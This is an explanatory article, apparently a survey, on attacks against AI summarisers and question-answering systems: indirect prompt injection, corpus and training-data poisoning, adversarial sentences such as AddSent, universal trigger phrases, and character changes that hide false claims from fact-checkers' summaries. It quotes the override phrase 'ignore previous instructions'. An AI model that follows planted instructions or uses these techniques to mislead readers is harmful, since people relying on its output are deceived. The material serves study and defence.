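# Attacks on AI summarisation and question answering, and the defences against them

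## How summarisers and question-answering systems work, and where an attacker can reach them

An automatic summariser produces a short version of a longer text, and a question-answering system produces an answer to a question in ordinary language. Both work from text that other people wrote, such as a news article, an inbox, a court filing or a handful of web pages, and the person who relies on the output often never opens the originals. An attacker who controls part of that text, or part of the data used to train the model, can change what that person believes. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since at least 2017, at first on small systems that marked an answer in a single paragraph and more recently on assistants built on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots.

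### Summaries and answers

An extractive summariser labels each sentence in its source 1 or 0 and copies the sentences labelled 1 into the summary. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences one word at a time, calculating each word from the source and the words it has already written. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) compares the two on a news article about Nik Wallenda, a high-wire performer who was about to walk on top of a 400-foot observation wheel in Florida. The extractive summary is three sentences copied from the article, while the abstractive one combines the height of the wheel, the date, his family and his earlier walks in new sentences.

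If an attacker has slipped a false sentence into an article, an extractive summariser can copy it word for word. Zhang and colleagues describe extractive summaries as inherently faithful and warn that abstractive systems may invent things, but extractive summaries are faithful only to the source.

Question answering divides in the same way. An extractive system marks a span of a given passage as the answer. The standard training dataset for such systems is *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. For example, one passage defines precipitation as water vapour that condenses and "falls under gravity". When asked what causes precipitation to fall, the system has to pick "gravity" out of all the possible spans.

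A generative system writes its answer instead, so it can draw on what the model learned in training as well as on the passage, and an attacker can target either source. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, found that their model correctly answered 11.8% of questions for which none of the passages it was given contained the answer. An extractive system would have scored zero on those questions.

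### Retrieval-augmented generation

In the same paper, Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the design that now underlies much question answering over large collections. RAG works in five steps.

1. **Index.** The operator cuts a collection of documents into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar matters get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
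2. **Score.** When a question *x* arrives, a second network turns it into a vector **q**(*x*). The retriever compares this with the vector **d**(*z*) of each passage *z* by taking their dot product: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.
3. **Fetch.** The retriever returns the *k* passages with the highest scores. Lewis and colleagues trained with *k* set to 5 or 10.
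4. **Join.** The program pastes the passages and the question into one text, the prompt, usually below some standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt).
5. **Generate.** The language model continues the prompt, and the continuation is the answer.

The joining step has changed since 2020. The original system paired the question with each passage separately, then averaged the results, weighting each by its passage's retrieval score. Current systems commonly put everything into a single prompt. A diagram in the taxonomy of attacks on AI from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, shows the system prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation and the fetched documents in one block of context.

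The scoring step matters most to an attacker. It uses a dot product to measure how closely a passage resembles the question, and does not account for whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A false passage that closely matches the question's wording can therefore outrank a true one that does not.

### Instructions and source text in one stream

Programmers of older software have a well-known way to stop content from being treated as commands. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a poorly written program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

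LLMs do not separate instructions from the documents they process. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and both the developer's instructions and the document are tokens in that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a document that a model is asked to process, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

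*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how badly models confuse instructions with data, using a test of 9,160 cases. In one case, the model must judge whether a remark about a product launch is positive or negative, and an unrelated request to name the word for a group of crows follows the remark. The researchers run the case once with the request among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the request in the data, where the model should treat it as more text to judge. If the word "murder" appears, the model has answered the request. Of the cases where the expected word appears when the request is an instruction, the separation score is the percentage where it does not appear when the request is data, so a model that separated the two perfectly would score 100%.

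None of the models Zverev and colleagues tested came close to fully separating instructions from data. Careful prompts and further training either failed to help much or made the models less useful. Those models dated from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones to prioritise their real instructions. David C regards all such measures as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish between the two, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the architecture so that the model represents a word differently when it arrives as data. In its tests, this improved separation but did not guarantee it.

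### Where an attacker can get in

The table lists the places where an outsider can influence a summary or an answer without breaking into the computer that runs the model.

| Point of access | What the attacker must be able to do | Name of the attack | Typical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Get examples into the data that developers will train on | Data poisoning | False, slanted or useless output, often only when a trigger word appears |
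| Searched collection | Add or edit a document, and make it score high enough to reach the top *k* | Corpus poisoning | A false answer, a slant on a topic, a refusal |
| The document itself | Write or alter the text that a user will ask the model to process | Adversarial example, or indirect prompt injection | A false statement, an omission, a malicious link, a leak |
| Link or stored memory | Get the user to open a link that fills in the prompt, or get text saved among the assistant's notes | Prompt injection by link, or memory poisoning | Slanted advice in later conversations, a leak |

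Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. An attacker may not need access to the developer's files, because developers scrape much of their data from the open web. NIST points out that some training sets are published as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. The attacker then has to wait for someone to train a model on the altered data. If the aim is a backdoor (misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input), the trigger must also appear in the trained model's input, either because the attacker puts it there or because it is a name or phrase that ordinary users will type.

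Corpus poisoning plants documents in the collection that a RAG system searches, without changing the model. An attacker can do this by editing a public wiki, or by using a company account that has permission to upload files. To work, a planted document must reach the top *k* results for the question and then steer the answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 studies whose main contribution is an attack, and 42 of them plant something before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence studies act mainly at that point, by checking what enters the collection. These counts reflect researchers' interest more than how often criminals use each attack.

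Xu and colleagues also separate studies by how specific the attacker's target is, which affects how hard the attack is. In some studies, the attacker knows the exact question in advance and writes a document to match it. In 31 of the 64, the attacker wants a broader effect, such as biasing every future answer about a company without knowing how people will phrase their questions, or extracting as much as possible of a private collection.

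An attacker can attack through the document itself without access to the training data or the collection, since anyone can, for example, send an email. The attack may be an adversarial example, in which the attacker alters the text so that the model makes a mistake a person would not, or an indirect prompt injection. The payload is the part of the planted text that causes the harm.

Links and memory are more recent additions. Some assistants accept a web link that contains a ready-made question, so an attacker can write the question and send out the link. Some also keep notes between conversations. A sentence that gets into the notes is included in later prompts, even after the user has closed the page it came from.

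The goals in the last column fit the three classes that security specialists use for any computer system. Four of them violate integrity: the output contains a false statement, omits something, takes a biased tone, or links to a malicious site. I expect omission to be the hardest for a reader to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Making the assistant refuse to answer is an attack on availability, and this might be enough for a firm that wants to keep it from discussing a competitor's product. A leak is a breach of privacy. An attacker can plant instructions in a document that cause the model to output whatever else is in its prompt, or can keep asking questions through the ordinary question box until the answers reveal the private contents of a collection.

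### Attacks and ordinary errors

Language models make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. An abstractive summariser may invent a date, and a retriever may fetch the wrong passage. NIST's taxonomy of attacks excludes such errors because it covers only deliberate interference.

The line between an error and an attack is less obvious for instructions. Zverev and colleagues set up a model as an email client and told it never to act on requests found in emails. They then asked it to summarise a message from a colleague, Daniel, who was planning a team event and wanted a reply to confirm receipt. The model sent the reply. This was an error, because Daniel was writing to a person and wasn't trying to manipulate the model. If a stranger had written the same sentence to trigger the reply, it would have been an attack, even though the model would have behaved identically.

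Something is therefore an attack only if someone put the text there to make the system go wrong. This can be hard to establish in a real incident, but in an experiment it is easy because the researcher plants the text. The researcher can also run the same question without the text to see how often the system goes wrong on its own.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the output is what the attacker wanted, by the study's own criterion. If a researcher plants one false document for each of 100 questions and the system returns the planted answer 40 times, the rate is 40%. If the system already gave 3 of those 40 answers before the documents were planted, the attack accounts for 37. A study that counts any output containing the planted name will report a higher rate than one that also requires the output to assert the false claim.

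Two other scores measure quality, and an attack may or may not show up in them. F1, for answers, runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of the words in the system's answer that are also in the correct one) with recall (the share of the words in the correct answer that the system produced):

F1 = 100 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so the shorter answer, scored against the longer one, has a precision of 2/2, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 67, although it is an acceptable answer. A system that returns "19 October 1521" when the correct answer is "19 October 1512" also gets an F1 of 67, because two of the three words match.

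ROUGE does a similar job for summaries, by comparing them with a reference summary that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Papers usually report each as an F1 on the 0 to 100 scale. Here is an invented reference of twenty words:

> The trial followed 480 patients for two years and found that the new drug cut strokes by 30 per cent.

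Without an attack, the summariser writes, "Over two years, patients on the new medicine had nearly a third fewer strokes." An attacker gets it to write "3 per cent" instead and changes nothing else.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure changed, 30 to 3 | 95 | 89 | 95 |
| Honest paraphrase | 35 | 13 | 29 |

The false summary wins by a wide margin, and a developer who watched only ROUGE would see nothing amiss.

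*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) shows the same effect at scale. It used an LLM to introduce a factual error into every sentence of reference summaries of films, changing as few words as possible. ROUGE-L fell from 100 to 81.61, while the paper's own score, which uses a language model to check facts against the script, fell from 95.42 to 40.81. That score's correlation with human ratings of factual accuracy was only 0.43 to 0.47, but ROUGE-L had a slightly negative correlation with the same kind of ratings on summaries of whole books. Even so, every paper that introduced a new summariser at the main computational linguistics conferences of 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022).

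A low attack success rate can make a defence look stronger than it is. For example, a filter that rejects any document containing a stock phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" will look excellent when tested on old attacks that all use the phrase. David C advises developers to be wary of such filters, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. An attacker who knew about this filter could quickly rephrase the attack to get past it. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks. NIST notes that developers have adopted most existing defences because they appear to work in practice, without proof that they always will. For such defences, a low success rate is good evidence only if the testers also tried adaptive attacks.

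## A misleading sentence added to a passage

The simplest attack on a question-answering system through its source text is to add one sentence to the passage. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this attack on the extractive systems then competing on SQuAD. The best system had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang suspected that much of that score came from matching keywords and answer types, so they added sentences that share many words with the question but don't answer it. The correct answer stays the same, so a system that changes its answer has made a mistake.

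Adversarial examples were already familiar in image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to see can change a system's output. Those systems are too sensitive to changes that don't matter. Jia and Liang were looking for the opposite weakness, which they call overstability. An overstable system fails to respond when changing one word changes what a sentence is about.

### Building the sentence

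Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Change the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms, and replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in a standard set of word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". The finished sentence will therefore be about something else and won't contradict the true answer.
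2. **Invent an answer.** The researchers sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. The fake answer for a person is always "Jeff Dean". The ABC question gets "Central Park".
3. **Make a statement.** About 50 handwritten grammar rules combine the two: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Correct it.** Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the true answer.

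The program then adds the sentence to the end of the passage. If several versions remain after step 4, AddSent tries each on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random, so the attacker needs no access to the system.

The paper's best-known example uses a passage about Super Bowl 50, which mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" BiDAF, a neural network that many researchers used at the time, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." to the end of the passage. This sentence is about a different game and gives a jersey number of 37, not an age of 38, but BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

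A second method, AddAny, does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one position at a time. At each position it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the system's expected F1 the most. The result is gibberish made largely of words from the question. AddAny can need thousands of queries per question, and it requires access to the probability the system assigns to each possible answer.

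### How the systems and people did

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They developed the attacks using four models, two versions each of BiDAF and the similar Match-LSTM network, then ran AddSent on twelve other models they had not used during development. The table gives rounded average F1 scores.

| | Original passage | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
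| All sixteen models | 75 | 47 | 36 | not run |
| Four development models | 76 | 43 | 31 | 7 |
| People | 93 | 89 | 80 | not run |

No model held up. The most robust, a version of a network named Mnemonic Reader, fell from 78.5 to 46.6.

Most of the drop in people's scores under AddSent comes from the way AddSent selects sentences. It counts the worst result over as many as five versions of a passage, and if five groups of people answer the same question, one group may well make a mistake whatever the passage says. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison, and people lost 3.4 points under it. When a development model answered wrongly under AddSent, its answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had led BiDAF to a wrong answer and found only one that arguably did answer the question.

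An attacker who doesn't know which model a target uses would do better with grammatical sentences than with gibberish. AddSent sentences chosen to fool one model also worked well on the other three. Gibberish was much more specific to the model it was tuned against. Word sequences tuned against the single-network version of BiDAF cut its F1 to 4.8, but Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on the same sequences.

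### When an added sentence works

The models were misled less often when the original passage repeated the question's wording. Of the questions that BiDAF still got right under attack, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The models were also misled less often when the question was short. AddSent changes at least one word of the question, and in a short question this may leave too little overlap for the added sentence to look relevant.

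Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, looked at which words of the question the model was using. They studied a newer SQuAD network with an F1 of about 84.6, and measured each word's influence with integrated gradients. This method starts from an empty question and moves in small steps towards the real one, adding up how much each part of the input raises or lowers the probability of the model's answer along the way:

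attribution of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *F* is the probability of the answer, *x* is the list of numbers that represents the question, *x*′ is the corresponding list for an empty question, and α runs from 0 (the empty question) to 1 (the real question). The attributions add up to the difference between the answer's probability given the real question and its probability given the empty one.

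For example, one question asked whose place Kubiak took after Super Bowl XXIV. The word "Super" had little influence on the model's answer, so an added sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" misled it. Another question contained the word "hotel", which did not occur in the passage, and adding a sentence with that word was enough to change the answer. An attack failed on a question about where Victoria ranks in Australia. AddSent had replaced "Australia", which had a strong influence on the answer, with "New Zealand".

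To test the pattern, Mudrakarta and colleagues took 1,000 attacks, of which 508 had fooled the model. When the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that had a strong influence, 63% of attacks failed, compared with 40% of the rest. The difference is real, but the lack of such a word predicts failure only loosely, since 37% of the attacks without one still worked. The researchers also rewrote failed sentences to keep the influential word. All five rewrites printed in their paper fooled the model, but three of them also moved the sentence to the front of the passage, so the word may not be the only reason they worked.

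### Retraining on misleading sentences

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on passages that contain such sentences. Jia and Liang tried it first. They ran only the first three steps of AddSent on the training set, because crowdsourcing corrections for all of it would have cost too much, and then trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together. F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and accuracy on ordinary passages hardly changed.

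They then altered the attack by putting the added sentence at the start of the passage and using new fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean". The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model with no special training. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had already seen. These shortcuts work on every altered training example, so those examples don't teach the model the harder task of checking whether a sentence is about the right thing. The original SQuAD examples don't teach this either, because their true answers are mostly in sentences that resemble the question.

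Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both shortcuts with AddSentDiverse, which inserts the sentence at a random position and draws the fake answer from all the other SQuAD answers of the same type. They trained a stronger descendant of BiDAF in three ways and measured F1 on five test sets. Altered passages made up 20% of the training data in the second and third ways.

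| Training data | Original passage | Sentence at end | Sentence at start | Random position | At start, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

The position of the misleading sentence mattered more than the choice of fake answers. Moving the sentence to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by about 28 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.

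Even with random placement and varied answers, the model had no direct way to tell that "domestic" and "foreign" are opposites. Wang and Bansal therefore marked each word in the question that had a synonym or antonym in the passage, and vice versa. With these marks, the model scored 78.91 when the misleading sentence came at the end of the passage. On ordinary passages it scored 84.49, almost level with the model trained on SQuAD alone. About two thirds of its errors under attack were on questions it also got wrong without the added sentence.

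This is a good result against one family of attacks, but all the test sentences came from variations of AddSent, so the test doesn't show how the model would cope with sentences made in other ways. More recent work has the same gap. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, a small university project, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) found that AddSent still lowers the share of exactly correct answers from ELECTRA-base, a small pre-trained model, from 85.46% to 68.90%. After training on AddSent examples, the best version reached 89.89% under attack and 90.73% on ordinary passages. But it was tested against the same attack it was trained on, and Jia and Liang's model had also looked well protected until they moved the added sentence.

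### One phrase for every passage

AddSent needs a new sentence for each question. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for a single phrase that an attacker could put in front of any passage to force a chosen answer. The phrase contains that answer, and they searched for the words to put around it.

The search starts with filler, such as "the" repeated several times, and improves the phrase word by word. A language model represents each word as a vector, and its designers can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which the vector would have to move to raise the model's error fastest. Here, "error" means failing to give the attacker's answer, so the attacker wants it to fall. If **e** is the current word's vector and ∇*L* is the gradient, averaged over a batch of passages, the attacker looks through the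 vocabulary for the word **e**′ that makes this product as low as possible:

(**e**′ − **e**) · ∇*L*

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, the current word were (1, 1) and the gradient were (2, −1). Switching to a word at (0, 2) would change the error by about (−1 × 2) + (1 × −1) = −3, while switching to one at (2, 1) would change it by about +2, so the search would rank the first higher. The formula is only an estimate, because it treats the error as changing in a straight line. The search therefore keeps several promising candidates at each position, runs the model on them to find the best, and repeats this over further batches.

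An attacker needs access to the model's internals to find the phrase, but not to use it. Wallace and colleagues made one phrase for each of four types of question and counted an attack as successful only if the model returned exactly the answer they had chosen. Against the BiDAF model, the phrases succeeded on 48.3% of "who" questions, 46.7% of "where", 44.0% of "when" and 31.6% of "why".

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 72% of "why" questions. This appears to be the result on a different model, a version of BiDAF with richer word vectors, after the researchers had queried that model to find which words of the phrase to delete. Phrases transfer between models unevenly, and the best phrase for "who" questions worked only 9.47% of the time on this same model.

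When the researchers cut every question down to its question word, such as "who?" or "when?", the attack's success rate on BiDAF rose to 100% for three of the four question types and 96.0% for "why". The phrase evidently works by looking like the right type of answer, and the other words of the question sometimes prevent the attack from working. The attacker can also swap in a new target answer without another search. Replacing one city with another in the "where" phrase raised its success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%.

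People can easily spot the phrases. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that the search updates each word separately, so a phrase of several words comes out as nonsense. A later method from 2021 generates the words together to make them read more naturally.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

BiDAF and similar models learned one narrow task from one dataset. Current LLMs learn from far more text, and many write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Misleading material in a passage still lowers their accuracy, by an amount that depends on how closely the material resembles an answer to the question.

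Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets. They ran each question alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a "hard negative", a distractor that an LLM had written for that question. They filtered out distractors that might help with the answer. They put the distractor straight into the prompt, whereas a planted document in a RAG system must first be retrieved. These are the scores of four of the models on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts.

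| Model | Question alone | Random document | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

A distractor written for the question lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the best clean score, by 50 points, while a random document barely changed it. The drop also varied by dataset, and on SealQA, another question-answering set, hard negatives lowered the model's score by only 1.6 points.

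Lee and colleagues also report a drop of up to 80% "in state-of-the-art models", but that figure comes from an 8-billion-parameter model, the second smallest tested. It is based on a harmonic mean over all eleven datasets, which a single very low score pulls down, and the model scored 0.8 on one of the tool-use tasks. The average drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was still 38.3%.

There is less evidence on whether the same distractors would mislead people than there was for AddSent. The closest comparison is *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), which used GPT-4 to write paragraphs containing plausible wrong answers to parts of a question. Participants answered 49 such questions about as well as people in an earlier study had answered ordinary ones. They saw only the relevant lines, which made the task easier than reading whole documents.

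Several plausible defences did little when Lee and colleagues tried them on Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose average score with hard negatives was 24.6. Better prompts raised the score to 25.0, while fine-tuning the model on examples with distractors lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful part of the text brought it to 33.4. On MuSiQue, however, none of these methods got the model above 22.4.

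Irrelevant text does much less harm on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

Those averages hide changes on individual questions. The researchers ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without, and compared the model's success rates. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's success rate on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 26.2 points, while gains on other questions offset part of the loss. GPT-5.5's fell by 10.0 points. These figures exclude the estimated effect of chance. Adding just ten tokens of nonsense also had a measurable effect.

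An attacker would find this hard to exploit, because the affected questions differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in any two models averaged 0.00. AddSent was easier to exploit, since one sentence could mislead many systems in a predictable direction. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the nonsense with a history of other questions and answers from the same benchmark, overall instability was the highest of any text they tried, probably because the history looked most like the task itself.

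The two papers seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Zhang and colleagues found that even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier, although going from medium to high effort did not further protect the worst-affected questions. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer when distractors were present. Hard questions probably lead to longer reasoning, which may explain some of that drop. The type of distractor could explain the rest, because made-up words give a model nothing to reason from, while a plausible wrong answer can enter an early step and persist through later ones. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) inserted whole extra tasks into the prompt and found that a wide range of reasoning models were easily distracted.

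It is only partly clear why irrelevant text affects a model's answers. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied five small open models, the newest from 2024, by measuring the score a model gives the correct next word before it turns scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1. A false statement that the capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. A true statement about the capital of France raised it by 1.8, presumably because it showed the model what sort of answer to give, though this does not show whether the score of "Paris" rose even more.

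Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift some of their attention from the question to that text, so they contribute less to the right answer. The researchers blocked about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks and kept most of the benefit of useful context. They chose the heads for their response to irrelevant text, and these are largely different from the heads that retrieve useful evidence. An AddSent-style sentence is harder to block this way because it looks like useful evidence.

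## Small changes to a source text that alter its summary

Jia and Liang made a question-answering system give a wrong answer by adding sentences to the source text. An attacker can also try to make a summariser leave out a point, which is easy to miss because a summary omits most of its source.

Many summarisers draw mostly on the opening sentences of a source, a tendency known as lead bias. They learn it from training data in which the important facts usually come first. When a summariser receives several articles in a row, it can also give extra weight to the first article. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) used these two tendencies to decide which sentences to alter.

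### Hiding a false story from a fact-checker

In one scenario, an attacker wants to spread a made-up story. Fact-checkers have begun to use automatic summaries to get through large amounts of news. The attacker publishes the story in several outlets, with its wording altered slightly so that the summariser drops the false claim. People who read the articles still see the claim, but the fact-checkers don't, so nobody debunks it. The attacker has no access to the summariser's parameters or training data.

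For changes to letters and words, the attack first picks its targets.

1. Take the first two or three sentences of the first article.
2. Score each word by TF-IDF, which multiplies how often the word occurs in a text by a number that is larger the fewer documents contain it. "The" scores close to zero and a rare surname scores high.
3. Keep only the high-scoring words that also occur in the summary.
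4. Alter those words.

Step 3 requires a summary of the unaltered text, so the attacker must be able to run the fact-checker's summariser or a similar one. The attack also assumes that the attacker's article comes first, but the fact-checker normally decides the order.

Thota and Nilizadeh did not use false stories. They altered ordinary news articles and scientific abstracts and checked whether the opening sentences still appeared in the summary. Their measure is

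exclusion = (1/*N*) × Σ *m*(*S*ᵢ, *D*′ᵢ)

*N* is the number of article sets, *S*ᵢ is the summary of set *i*, and *D*′ᵢ is that set's altered opening. *m* is 1 if the altered sentences are absent from the summary and 0 if they are present. Inclusion is 1 minus exclusion. The following invented example has five article sets.

| Article set | Sentence in summary before the change | Sentence in summary after the change | What a reader learns after the change |
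|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Nothing about the claim |
| B | Yes | No | The claim, in other words |
| C | Yes | Yes | The claim |
| D | No | No | Nothing about the claim |
| E | Yes | Yes | The claim |

The attack hid the claim in only one of the five sets, although measured exclusion rose by 40 points, from 20% to 60% (3/5). Set D already excluded the claim before the change, and a reader still learns the claim from summary B, which is counted as one of the two new exclusions.

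### Results for eleven changes

The researchers tried four changes to letters, three to words, three to sentences and one to the order of the documents. They tested three summarisation models, BART, T5 and Pegasus, and three chatbots of the time, GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The table gives the percentage of news summaries that included the opening sentences. The examples in brackets come from a sentence about a court hearing for Anissa Weier.

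| Change | BART | T5 | Pegasus | GPT-3.5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 87 | 83 | 83 | 93 | 91 | 95 |
| Insert a letter (Weiier) | 19 | 24 | 26 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Delete a letter (Weir) | 17 | 21 | 24 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Swap two letters (Wieer) | 27 | 26 | 27 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Replace a letter with a look-alike | 14 | 19 | 20 | 81 | 87 | 83 |
| Delete a word | 23 | 27 | 22 | 78 | 80 | 76 |
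| Use a synonym ("listening" for "hearing") | 36 | 44 | 39 | 87 | 90 | 89 |
| Write a word in look-alikes | 16 | 18 | 18 | 37 | 65 | 33 |
| Write the sentence in look-alikes | 12 | 18 | 17 | 37 | 67 | 29 |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 14 | 27 | 25 | 84 | 88 | 76 |
| Move the sentence to the end | 20 | 15 | 12 | 29 | 35 | 16 |
| Move the first document to the end | 11 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 19 | 12 |

Every change made the three older models include the sentence roughly half as often or less. Typing errors barely affected the chatbots, and synonyms lowered their inclusion rates by at most 6 points. The chatbots usually left the sentence out only when it moved to the end or, for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, when look-alike characters replaced a whole word or sentence. Results were similar for the scientific abstracts, although GPT-3.5 did better there when look-alikes replaced a whole word, including the sentence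 58% of the time.

Thota and Nilizadeh used only the unaltered text as a control. GPT-3.5 left out the opening sentences 8.6% of the time when a letter was inserted and 7.3% of the time when nothing was changed. They did not report the effect of altering an unimportant word, so their results don't show whether carefully choosing which words to alter made any difference.

### Missing sentences and missed matches

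An attack that keeps a sentence out of the summary succeeds only if the sentence's content is missing too. The formula compares the summary with the altered sentence, but the paper doesn't explain how closely the two must match. If the altered sentence contains "Weir" and the summary corrects the name to "Weier" and reports the hearing accurately, a strict comparison would still count the sentence as excluded.

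The comparison between summary and source can't have been completely strict, because chatbots usually reword what they summarise, yet GPT-3.5 scored 93% on the unaltered text and typing errors hardly lowered that. BART's results are harder to explain. Its inclusion rate fell from 87% to 14% when the sentence was paraphrased, even though the same claim was still at the top of the same article, where lead bias should favour it. Either BART is extremely sensitive to wording, or the measure missed many sentences that BART had included in a reworded form.

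In one published example, an article reported that a utility company had asked residents of Samara, a Russian city hosting World Cup matches, to shower in pairs to save water for visiting fans. After the researchers rewrote the word "save" with look-alike characters, the summary no longer mentioned the request.

The paper's ROUGE scores don't depend on finding the altered sentence, but they are weak evidence that small changes alter a summary until someone explains a pattern in the appendix. BART's ROUGE-1 score on news fell from 0.325 to 0.172 when a letter was missing. The appendix gives separate scores for summaries that kept the altered sentence. These are lower than the overall scores by exactly 0.03 for every change to letters or words and exactly 0.12 for every other change, in all 66 cases across three models and two datasets. Averages over different groups of summaries would not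 normally differ by a constant.

The results for moved text are more convincing because the wording stays the same, so a failed match can't explain the drop. They show strong lead bias in all six models. But moving text has drawbacks as an attack. An attacker who moves a false claim to the end of an article also hides it from many human readers, and only the fact-checker can move a whole article to the end of the set.

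Thota and Nilizadeh tested no defences. Researchers repeating the experiment could convert all look-alike characters to ordinary letters before comparing, and ask people whether the summary states the claim in any wording.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

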